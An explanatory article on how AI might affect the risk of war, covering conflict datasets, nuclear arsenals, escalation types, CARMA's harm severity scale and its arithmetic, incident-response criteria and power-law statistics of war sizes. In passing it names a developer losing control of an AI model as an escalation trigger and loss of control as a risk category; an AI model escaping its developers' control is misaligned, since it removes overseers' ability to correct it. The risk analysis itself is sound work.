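# AI and the risk of war: how severity scales tell regional, great-power and nuclear war apart

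## What counts as a regional, a great-power and a global war?

Wars range from clashes that end within days, with a few dozen dead, to the two world wars. Researchers and governments are asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make war more likely or more destructive, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of war. Some AI risk assessments therefore rank wars, along with other harms, on a severity scale. The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment uses a scale with six levels. The vocabulary comes from the study of war and from nuclear strategy, which use several everyday words in a narrower sense than newspapers do.

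In ordinary speech, people mix three ways of sorting wars: by who fights, where they fight and how many people die. "Regional war" refers mostly to place. The fighting stays in one part of the world, and no great powers fight each other. "Great-power war" refers to the participants, since the forces of at least two great powers must fight each other directly. In a global war, several great powers fight in more than one region. None of these terms specifies a number of deaths, so a regional war can kill far more people than a brief naval battle between two great powers.

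### How researchers count

Conflict researchers use deaths to decide whether a war has taken place. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden, records a "state-based armed conflict" when a government fights another organised party over who governs or who holds a territory, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. The conflict counts as a war in any year with 1,000 or more such deaths. Each year is classified separately, so a long conflict can be a war one year and a minor conflict the next.

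Uppsala University counts civilians who die in crossfire or under bombardment as battle deaths, but it records the deliberate killing of civilians separately, as "one-sided violence". In its *UCDP* release for 2025, one-sided violence accounts for about 76,500 of the roughly 244,600 deaths in organised violence, nearly a third.

J. David Singer and Melvin Small began the other widely used collection, the Correlates of War, which goes back to 1816. The project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among combatants within twelve months. An interstate war must also have states on both sides. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that only military deaths count towards the threshold, including those of soldiers who die later of wounds or of disease in the war zone. A state is a participant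 if it loses 100 soldiers or sends at least 1,000 into active combat.

Both projects use a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but only Uppsala counts civilians. A year of bombing that killed 5,000 civilians and 200 soldiers would therefore be a war under the Uppsala rule but not under the Correlates of War rule. Death counts are also imprecise. Sarkees notes that sources on the same war can differ by a factor of two or three, and that governments have reasons to understate or exaggerate their losses. Where sources give only total casualties, Correlates of War coders assume three wounded for each death. Uppsala's coders discard figures they consider unreliable and publish low, best and high estimates.

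Many hostile acts between states kill nobody. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another, short of war. These disputes range from threats alone to actual combat, and Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, notes that they include conflicts with no deaths. Whether "conflicts" appear to have become more or less frequent can therefore depend on the threshold used to count them.

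### Great powers and nuclear-armed states

A great power, or major power, is a state with the military reach to affect security far beyond its own region. No test settles which states qualify. The United States, Russia and China are on almost every current list, Britain and France are on most, and Germany and Japan are on some. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) describes a list with dates of entry and exit, because states lose the status and sometimes regain it. These dates can change how a war is classified. The project counts China as a major power from 1950, which would make the Korean War a war between great powers.

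In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use "non-great-power conflict" for conflicts other than wars between great powers. The term covers civil wars, wars between smaller states, proxy wars (in which outside powers back local fighters), and wars between a great power and a state that is not one. By this definition, Russia's war in Ukraine is a non-great-power conflict, regardless of its size or how much support other great powers send.

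A state can have nuclear weapons without being a great power. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia own around 83 per cent of the usable stockpile, and China has about 620 warheads. Four of the nine states are not usually considered great powers, so a nuclear war could begin without involving a great power.

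The class a conflict falls into can depend on whether it is judged by deaths, location or nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine and the brief fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are both regional by location. The war in Ukraine is far deadlier, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 by Uppsala University's count, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in the world. Uppsala lists the clash between India and Pakistan as a conflict between states but does not call it a war. Its death toll is a poor guide to how dangerous it was, however, because both countries, unlike Ukraine, have nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

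### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Strategic nuclear weapons threaten an opponent's homeland, usually from a great distance. The American ones are intercontinental missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombs and missiles on heavy bombers. Tactical, or non-strategic, weapons are meant for a battlefield or a single theatre of war, and include bombs for fighter aircraft. The distinction depends more on planned use than on hardware. Kristensen and Korda class the American B61-12 bomb as non-strategic and the B61-13, another version, as strategic. The distinction means less for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, because a missile of modest range can reach the other side's capital.

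Tactical weapons are a substantial part of the Russian arsenal. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for strategic forces, which leaves about 2,000 for other roles. Kristensen and Korda think the total is lower, perhaps 4,400.

States that practise deterrence try to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. Between nuclear-armed states, the threat works only if the victim could still carry it out after being struck first, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines, which are hard to find, help provide it, as do large numbers of missiles in separate silos. China has loaded missiles into new silo fields, is developing an early-warning system and may keep a submarine with nuclear warheads on near-continuous patrol. Kristensen and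 Korda judge that its small deployment of warheads, when paired with early warning, is apparently meant to strengthen its second strike.

A counterforce attack targets the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, to destroy its means of retaliation. A government that believes such an attack could succeed against it may feel pressure to fire early. When both sides in a war use nuclear weapons, strategists call this a nuclear exchange.

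### How a war starts and how it grows

Escalation is any increase in the violence or extent of a conflict. *Back to the Brink*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), distinguishes vertical escalation, where the fighting becomes more intense, from horizontal escalation, where it spreads to other places, times or domains, such as from land into space. A regional war can therefore become global even if the types of weapons stay the same. It can also turn nuclear within its own region.

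Escalation can also be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, and the differences matter for AI because each calls for a different safeguard.

- In deliberate escalation a government raises the stakes on purpose, for instance by bombing a capital to force a surrender.
- In inadvertent escalation the act is deliberate but its effect on the opponent is unforeseen. Had Pakistan taken India's strikes on its bases for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal, and had India not foreseen that reading, a nuclear alert in response would have been a case of it.
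- In accidental escalation nobody in authority chose the act at all. A missile launches through a malfunction, or an officer fires without orders.

HCSS observes that escalation of any of these kinds tends to lead to further escalation, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that incidents can escalate a crisis, but that few wars have broken out without the authorisation of political leaders. If that pattern holds, a malfunctioning machine is more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start a war without one.

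It follows that "AI raises the risk of war" can mean at least two things. AI might make it more likely that a war starts, or it might make it more likely that a war already under way draws in more states or deadlier weapons. Kempkey and colleagues write the route from small wars to a great-power war as a product:

P(GPC | NGPC) = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

GPC is great-power conflict and NGPC non-great-power conflict. The first factor on the right is the rate at which small wars occur. Next comes the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, then the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate. The last factor is the chance that attempts to defuse the pressure fail. (The notation is a little loose. Because the first factor is itself a rate, the product is closer to an expected number of great-power wars per period than to a probability given that one small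 war has begun.)

The distinction matters because AI could raise the risk of great-power war in different ways that need very different remedies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 small wars begin in a decade, great powers take opposite sides in a quarter of them, a fifth of those come under pressure to escalate, and diplomacy fails in one in ten of the cases under pressure. That gives 0.1 great-power wars per decade, or one per century. The rate would double if AI doubled only the number of small wars or only the failure rate of diplomacy. The remedy would be to prevent small wars in the first case and to protect communication between rivals in the second.

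Kempkey and colleagues place most of AI's effect in the later factors. In their account, AI adds pressure to escalate and weakens the habits and channels that used to contain escalation, but it does not open a new route from small wars to large ones. They do not quantify the effect, and they warn that "likely" in their paper describes only the direction in which a factor moves.

### What "AI-linked" means

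A war is AI-linked, in the sense that matters for a risk assessment, if AI changed at least one of four things on the way to it or during its growth:

- **The motive.** A government that expects a rival's lead in AI to leave it helpless in ten years may prefer to fight now.
- **The balance of forces.** Better drones, cyberattacks or methods of finding submarines could alter who would win, or who believes they would.
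- **The information that leaders see.** A faked video or a wrong warning could make an opponent look as if it were about to attack.
- **The action taken.** A machine might fire, or an officer might follow a machine's recommendation that he would once have questioned.

Published accounts of military AI fit this division fairly well. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, worry about technical failures and operator errors, changes in the environment in which commanders decide, and how rivals perceive the stability between them. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many of these systems. Much about its use is secret, but the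 working assumption is that AI serves mainly in support tasks such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in targeting or launch decisions. SIPRI warns that advances in civilian AI could also undermine international peace.

AI counts as a cause of a war only if the war would have been less likely, or smaller, without it. Its use in the war is not enough. Maas and colleagues recall that navies fired torpedoes that homed in on sound during the Second World War, and that the US military planned its logistics with an AI program, DART, in the Gulf War of 1991. The Pentagon's research agency claimed that DART alone had repaid 30 years of spending on AI, but nobody thinks it caused the war or made it spread.

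By that standard, no war has yet been credibly attributed to AI. The works that connect AI with great-power or nuclear war rely on mechanisms, historical comparison and hypothetical cases. Maas and colleagues, for example, outline six scenarios in which AI in, around or against nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe. Conflict statistics could not show whether AI caused a war, because Uppsala's coders record what the parties say they are fighting over, and the only options are government, territory or both. If fear of a rival's AI drove a state to seize a piece of land, the coders would record the war as a dispute about territory.

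## How do severity scales for AI separate a border clash from a nuclear war?

Engineers assess nuclear power plants and spacecraft using probabilistic risk assessment, which combines estimates of how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI systems. The six harm severity levels (HSL-1 to HSL-6) of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) come from the paper's framework.

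An assessor starts with a property of an AI system, such as its skill at planning, traces how that property could lead to harm, and then looks up the harm in a table. Harm may result whether the system succeeds or fails. The examples at HSL-6 include a system that plans well enough to create and use new weapons of mass destruction, and one that leaders trust for advice on geopolitical strategy but that overlooks important possibilities.

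### What each level contains

The table covers deaths, money, jobs, the economy, the environment, social order and relations between states. These are the entries that bear most directly on war:

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Geopolitical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A diplomatic dispute that leads to small trade sanctions |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | Rising tension between neighbours, border skirmishes |
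| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | A regional conflict that escalates to limited warfare |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | Major-power conflict in a strategic region |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | A large invasion or conventional war, or a major power's defeat |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Nuclear war between major nuclear powers |

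Each number is the minimum for its level. A nuclear war at the bottom of HSL-6 would kill 25 million times as many people as a border clash at the bottom of HSL-2.

The lower levels begin near Uppsala University's thresholds. HSL-2 starts at 20 deaths, compared with 25 for an armed conflict, and HSL-3 starts at 700, compared with 1,000 for a war. But Uppsala's thresholds apply to a single year, while an assessor using CARMA's table adds up the deaths in a whole scenario. An insurgency that killed 40 people a year for 20 years would never count as a war in Uppsala's data, but its 800 deaths would put it in HSL-3.

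At the higher levels, the wording is harder to interpret than the numbers. "Major power conflict" could mean a war between major powers or any war involving one. Wisakanto and colleagues give the Iraq War as an example of HSL-4, which suggests the broader meaning, because Iraq was not a major power. Their examples for the two levels above are the Second World War and a third world war.

An event's death toll and its description can also put it at different levels. Suppose American and Chinese warships exchange fire and 30 sailors die. The death toll puts the clash in HSL-2, but it is also a major-power conflict, probably in a strategic region, which puts it in HSL-4. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate every kind of harm that applies and to note the range of levels that could result. When members of a team disagree, they keep the highest well-argued estimate to avoid understating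 a risk, and the same caution would put the clash in HSL-4. An assessor may also enter one scenario several times, here as a fairly likely HSL-2 event that ends the same day and as a much less likely HSL-6 event that grows into nuclear war. This seems better for war, because most of the danger in such a clash comes from what might follow.

Nuclear war appears only at HSL-6, and only between major nuclear powers. An assessor would have to rate a nuclear war between India and Pakistan by the number of deaths, and the rating would depend largely on how many people starved in other countries.

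### Where the boundaries come from

The boundaries come from a formula. In the Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues start at the eighth number, 21, and multiply by one more Fibonacci number for each level:

HSL(n) = Round(F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7))

The result is the upper end of level n in deaths, which is also where the next level begins:

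- HSL-2 begins at 21, rounded to 20.
- HSL-3 begins at 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700.
- HSL-4 begins at 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000.
- HSL-5 begins at 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, rounded to 3.5 million.
- HSL-6 begins at 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, rounded to 500 million.

(One more step would end HSL-6 at about 117 billion deaths, more than ten times the number of people alive, so in practice the top level has no upper limit.)

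The steps between levels widen from 34-fold to 55-fold, 89-fold and then 144-fold. Wisakanto and colleagues write that this faster-than-exponential progression reflects how AI impacts can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. They also say they tuned the formula, choosing the starting number and the number of levels to fit "meaningful and practical scales for harm severity".

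The cascade argument supports a scale whose boundaries rise by multiplication, because harm multiplies when one failure sets off several others. A scale with equal steps of, say, 10,000 deaths would be useless at both ends. But the argument does not show that the factor should grow from 34 to 144. With a constant factor of about 71 between the same end points, the boundaries would be 20, 1,400, 100,000, 7 million and 500 million deaths. A war with 60,000 dead would then drop from HSL-4 to HSL-3, and one with 5 million dead from HSL-5 to HSL-4.

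Wisakanto and colleagues also offer no data on war to support the widening. Nuclear weapons kill so many people so quickly that a war might jump from millions of deaths to hundreds of millions. That could justify one wide gap just below HSL-6, at a position that depends on arsenals, targets and harvests, but not a steady widening that starts with plane crashes. The widening makes the scale finer for small harms than for large ones, so a war with 4 million deaths and a war with 400 million are both HSL-5.

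### The exchange rate between deaths and dollars

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death figures first, then translated them into amounts of other harms that they consider equally bad. They equate one death with $10 million at HSL-1, HSL-2, HSL-3 and HSL-5. HSL-4, however, begins at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. At the usual rate, the dollar figure would be $400 billion.

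This looks like a slip, perhaps just a missing zero. As printed, the dollar boundary rises about 6-fold from HSL-3 to HSL-4 and then 875-fold to HSL-5. With $400 billion, the steps would be 57-fold and 88-fold, close to those for deaths. The figure is worth checking against CARMA's workbook before use, because it can change how a war is classified. A short war that killed few people but did $100 billion of damage would be HSL-4 at the printed boundary and HSL-3 at $400 billion.

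HSL-6 also departs from the rate of $10 million per death, with $400 trillion for 500 million deaths, or $800,000 each. This may be deliberate, since the usual rate would put the boundary at $5 quadrillion, more than everything in the world is worth on any usual estimate.

Any such rate is a value judgement. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which studies when an AI incident should prompt an international response, points out that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on any single severity scale treats them as comparable, and that harms that are easy to count tend to get more attention. It also reports a practical fault in the scale it used. Two test cases reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. The same difficulty would arise with war, which kills people,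 displaces them, destroys property and disrupts trade all at once. A war just below the HSL-4 boundary in four columns of CARMA's table is arguably worse than one just above it in a single column.

### How severity and likelihood combine

Severity is half of the assessment. The other half is a likelihood level, a band of odds that an outcome of the given severity will occur within a set period, for example one year or five. Each band covers a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues then look up the two levels in a matrix and read off a risk level from 0 to 9:

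| Chance within the period | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
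| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The assessor estimates a scenario's likelihood by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, an AI system that can locate missile submarines exists within five years (1 in 10). A government uses it in a crisis, and its opponent fears for its nuclear forces (1 in 10). The opponent fires first, and nuclear war follows (1 in 10). The product is 1 in 1,000, which gives a score of 8 at HSL-6.

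The bands are so broad because nobody could defend those three numbers with much confidence. If all three guesses were three times too low, the true chance would be 27 times the estimate, or about 1 in 37, and the score would rise by one point to 9. If all three were three times too high, the true chance would be 1 in 27,000 and the score would fall by one point to 7.

Because of this tolerance, very different risks can get the same score. A 1-in-1,000 chance of HSL-6 and a 1-in-10 chance of HSL-4 both score 8. At the lower bounds of the two levels, expected deaths are 500,000 for the nuclear war (500 million divided by 1,000) and 4,000 for the lesser conflict (40,000 divided by 10). In several cases, the risk with fewer expected deaths scores higher. A 1-in-10 chance of HSL-5, for example, scores 9, although its expected deaths at the lower bound are 350,000.

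The problem is worst near the top, where the scores stop at 9. Lower down, the matrix follows expected deaths more closely: a 1-in-100-million chance of HSL-6 and a 1-in-100 chance of HSL-3 both score 6, with five and seven expected deaths respectively. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which risks deserve a closer look, but a poor way to rank a likely regional war against an unlikely nuclear one. For that, it is better to use each scenario's severity and likelihood, which Wisakanto and colleagues keep in a separate table and advise readers to consult.

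When several scenarios concern the same group of AI properties, the framework's summary shows the highest score among them and does not add up their chances. Suppose an assessor finds ten independent routes to nuclear war, each with a chance of 1 in 500. Each route scores 8, and so does the group, although the chance that at least one leads to war is about 1 in 50, which would score 9. War is not one of the six broad categories that the framework uses by default to sum up harm to society, so an assessor has to file it under a heading such as governance breakdown or critical infrastructure failure, or set up a category for it.

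The score of 8 for the submarine case is best treated as a record of three guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on judgement. They say that people find it hard to tell low probabilities apart, that nobody can properly validate estimates for unprecedented events, and that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. They present no complete assessment of an AI system, and their workbook was still in early user testing in 2025.

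### Scales that stop earlier

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer severity levels. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants rated 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and estimated how likely each was to cause harm of each severity within five years. "Substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Severe" harm means 100 casualties to a million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion in losses. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

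On this scale, a border clash that kills 30 people is two levels below a nuclear war, while CARMA's scale has four levels between them. The First World War, which killed well over ten million people, and a nuclear war that killed a billion would both be rated "catastrophic". The "severe" level covers both a clash with 150 dead and a regional war with 900,000. These levels are coarse, but they suit the purpose of Saeri and colleagues, who wanted to know which of 24 risks to deal with first. Any risk that could plausibly kill a million people will be near the top of that list. The list does not show whether AI makes a regional war or a nuclear war more likely.

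The two scales also equate a death with very different amounts of money. In the Delphi study, the top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of CARMA's usual rate. A war could therefore count as catastrophic because of its damage long before it had killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. A participant who gave a risk a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been picturing a market crash. An AI-linked war would fall mainly under "weapons and cyberattacks", or under competition between AI developers or states.

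California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident meets it if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Both figures are within CARMA's HSL-2, the level of border skirmishes and plane crashes.

### Wars that never reach the scale

A severity scale doesn't help if an earlier rule excludes a war before anyone measures its severity. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria sort incidents into three groups: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. The second is whether the incident is in scope, and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the same project,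 gives military use as an example of something out of scope.

Gomez and colleagues defer to existing regulatory exemptions for this exclusion, and note that jurisdictions differ over military and national security uses. One of their ten test cases was the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. They discarded it at the second criterion, before considering any question about deaths.

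The order of the criteria widens the gap. The third criterion calls for immediate escalation, without waiting for proof of harm, if an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or if its developer loses control of it. The last criterion covers near misses. Both would fit an AI fault in a nuclear early-warning system that nearly set off a launch. But if the applicable regulations exempt military systems, an assessor would discard the case at the second criterion, before reaching either.

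Hostile acts short of war are still in scope. Gomez and colleagues escalated a case in which a Chinese-linked group used an AI coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, and another in which Russia's GRU funded influence campaigns with AI-generated news articles. The GRU is a military intelligence agency, so the exclusion seems to depend on how people used the AI rather than who they were. Such criteria could cover some of the hostility that precedes a war, but stop covering events once soldiers begin to use AI themselves.

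Their fourth criterion would be worth borrowing for a scale of wars. Under it, an assessor groups incidents that share a root cause within a certain period and judges them together, since harms that look minor one at a time can be serious in total. Thirty clashes on the same border with 30 deaths each would be thirty HSL-2 events if the assessor entered them separately, but one HSL-3 event with 900 deaths if grouped.

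### Levels that trigger a response

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which Wisakanto co-wrote, presents the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in June 2025. Unlike CARMA's levels, its tiers group AI systems by expected harm, which depends on likelihood as well as severity. Developers commit in advance to measures for each tier. The closest equivalent to these tiers in CARMA's framework is the score from 0 to 9.

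Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows, as in nuclear safety and aviation. Where the margins of error would be too wide, they recommend scenarios. The full version of a harmful scenario defines the highest tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. Where scenarios are also impossible, they recommend testing what a system can do. They deal mainly with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and do not say which method suits war. Scenarios seem the best fit because the probabilities are so uncertain, and the geopolitical column in CARMA's table already resembles a series of partial versions of a nuclear war. But such tiers are useful only if small conflicts tend to lead to large ones.

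Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. They want larger buffers where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is greater, both of which apply to nuclear war. If an assessor put the chance of an HSL-6 war at 1 in 500, a tenfold buffer would raise that to 1 in 50 and the score on CARMA's matrix from 8 to 9.

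The participants also thought that developers should classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, because a new attacker or a new way around its safeguards can make an old system more dangerous. Governments can collect some of the information this requires, such as what hostile groups are able to do, more easily than companies can. The participants argued that governments and the public, not the companies that build the systems, should decide how much risk to accept. The report does not address the problem this creates for military AI, where the government that decides how much risk of war is acceptable may also be the one that wants to use the system.

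## Where do real wars fall on the scale, and how often does a small one grow?

CARMA's framework counts "human deaths" without restricting the cause, so an assessor should include people killed in battle, other civilian deaths, and deaths from hunger or disease caused by the war. The table places eight conflicts on the scale twice, first by deaths and then by the levels' geopolitical descriptions.

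| Conflict | Deaths from all causes | Level by deaths | Level by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley clash, 2020 | At least 24 | HSL-2 | HSL-2, border skirmish |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | About 7,000 | HSL-3 | HSL-3, limited regional war |
| Korea, 1950–53 | 2 million to 3 million | HSL-4 | HSL-4, major-power conflict in a strategic region |
| Iraq, from 2003 | 150,000 to 1 million | HSL-4 | HSL-4, the framework's own example |
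| Second Congo War, from 1998 | A few hundred thousand to 5.4 million | HSL-4 or HSL-5 | HSL-3, regional conflict |
| Russia's war on Ukraine, from 2022 | Several hundred thousand, with at least 94,700 in 2025 | HSL-4 | HSL-5, large invasion |
| First World War | 15 million to 20 million | HSL-5 | HSL-5, large conventional war |
| Second World War | 60 million to 85 million | HSL-5 | HSL-5, the framework's own example |

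The 2025 figure for Ukraine comes from Uppsala University. The others are rounded, commonly cited totals, and estimates for Iraq and Congo differ by a factor of five or more. The levels are so wide that these figures are still good enough to choose one for every war except Congo's.

Most of the deaths in Congo came from disease and hunger, so the toll depends on how many people would have died without the war. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 5.4 million deaths from household surveys that continued after the 2003 peace. Critics thought the peacetime death rate it assumed was too low. If its estimate is right, this regional war killed more people than the Korean War, in which American and Chinese armies fought each other.

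By contrast, Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine was a large invasion by any reading, which matches the description of HSL-5. But at the 2025 pace, the war would take about 37 years to reach that level's minimum of 3.5 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues put the Iraq War in HSL-4, though it also began with a large invasion, so they can't have meant that every large invasion belongs in HSL-5.

An assessor who followed the advice to keep the highest well-argued estimate would put both Congo and Ukraine in HSL-5, the same level as a world war that killed over ten times as many people as either. Deaths seem to be the better guide to the harm a past war did. But a future war has no death toll yet, so an assessor will probably start from the description and rate a war like Congo's HSL-3. At a 1 in 50 chance, that war would score 6 on CARMA's risk matrix, whereas an HSL-5 war would score 8.

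Counting only battle deaths, as the Correlates of War Project does, would move Congo down to HSL-4 at most. The Second World War would stay in HSL-5, with about 16.6 million battle deaths in the project's data, as cited in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019). Statistics on war sizes rest almost entirely on battle deaths because these are easier to count, so they understate how high a war would fall on CARMA's scale.

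### Why war sizes have a heavy tail

Most wars are much smaller than the ones people remember. The Correlates of War data contain 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Half killed fewer than about 7,900 people in battle, and three-quarters killed fewer than 26,625, which is still HSL-3. Yet *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 93,334 battle deaths for interstate wars since 1946, well inside HSL-4. A few enormous wars pull the average far above the typical case. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

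Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, studied the pattern in the 1940s. He sorted deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, by magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of people killed. A clash with 10 dead has magnitude 1, a war with 1,000 dead has magnitude 3, and each further step means ten times as many deaths. (On this measure HSL-2 begins at 1.3, HSL-3 at 2.8, HSL-4 at 4.6, HSL-5 at 6.5 and HSL-6 at 8.7.) Richardson argued that new wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law:

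Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for all x above some minimum

Here x is the number of battle deaths, and the exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, so a smaller α means more very large wars. Clauset illustrates how strange such distributions are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

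Clauset finds that a power law with an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07, fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars fit less well. From the exponent one can work out the chance that a war which has passed a deaths will go on to pass b deaths:

P(at least b, given at least a) = (b/a)^(−(α − 1)) = (b/a)^(−0.53)

A war that has just reached 40,000 battle deaths, the floor of HSL-4, would have to grow 87.5 times larger, to 3.5 million deaths, to reach HSL-5. With Clauset's exponent, the chance of that is 87.5^(−0.53), or about 0.09, which is roughly one such war in eleven. The margin of error in the exponent puts the chance anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent. *How bad could a war get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew on six papers and a book whose estimates of the exponent run from 1.35 to 1.74, which gives a chance between 4 and 21 per cent.

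The formula fits the record reasonably well. It implies that about two of the 51 wars should have passed 3.5 million battle deaths, and the two world wars did. Because only the ratio of b to a matters, a war with 10,000 dead and a war with a million dead have the same chance, about 30 per cent, of growing tenfold. A power law doesn't account for exhaustion, which might be expected to stop the larger war sooner.

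The formula becomes unreliable beyond the largest wars in the data. It gives a war that has reached HSL-5 a 7 per cent chance of reaching HSL-6, at 500 million battle deaths. That is 30 times the battle deaths of the Second World War and more than the number of soldiers in all its armies. Other curves fit the data about as well but give very different odds for wars larger than any so far. A war could reach HSL-6 only by killing civilians on an unprecedented scale, most plausibly with nuclear weapons, and the record of past battles is no basis for estimating how likely that is.

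### Is the peace since 1945 unusual?

States have fought few very large wars with each other since 1945. War may have become less likely because of nuclear weapons, trade, democracy or alliances. The lull could also be luck, since a heavy-tailed process produces long quiet stretches even when the underlying risk stays the same.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the second possibility, and his 2019 chapter gives the same results. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which the 95 wars began but drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of the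 simulations contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11 per cent contained one as violent as 1914 to 1939.

Even if the risk of war had not changed, periods like the long peace since 1945 would be fairly common. Clauset calculates that large wars would have to stay this rare for another hundred years to provide convincing statistical evidence that the risk had fallen. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

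However, Clauset's test is weak evidence that the risk is constant. It covers only 95 wars, few of them large, so it could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic change. He also counts deaths in absolute numbers, as CARMA does, although the world's population has grown about eightfold since 1823. If the number of deaths stayed constant, the average person's risk of dying in battle would have fallen greatly. Clauset objects to dividing by population because wars don't grow in proportion to it. For example, doubling Canada's population would not make a war in Yemen deadlier.

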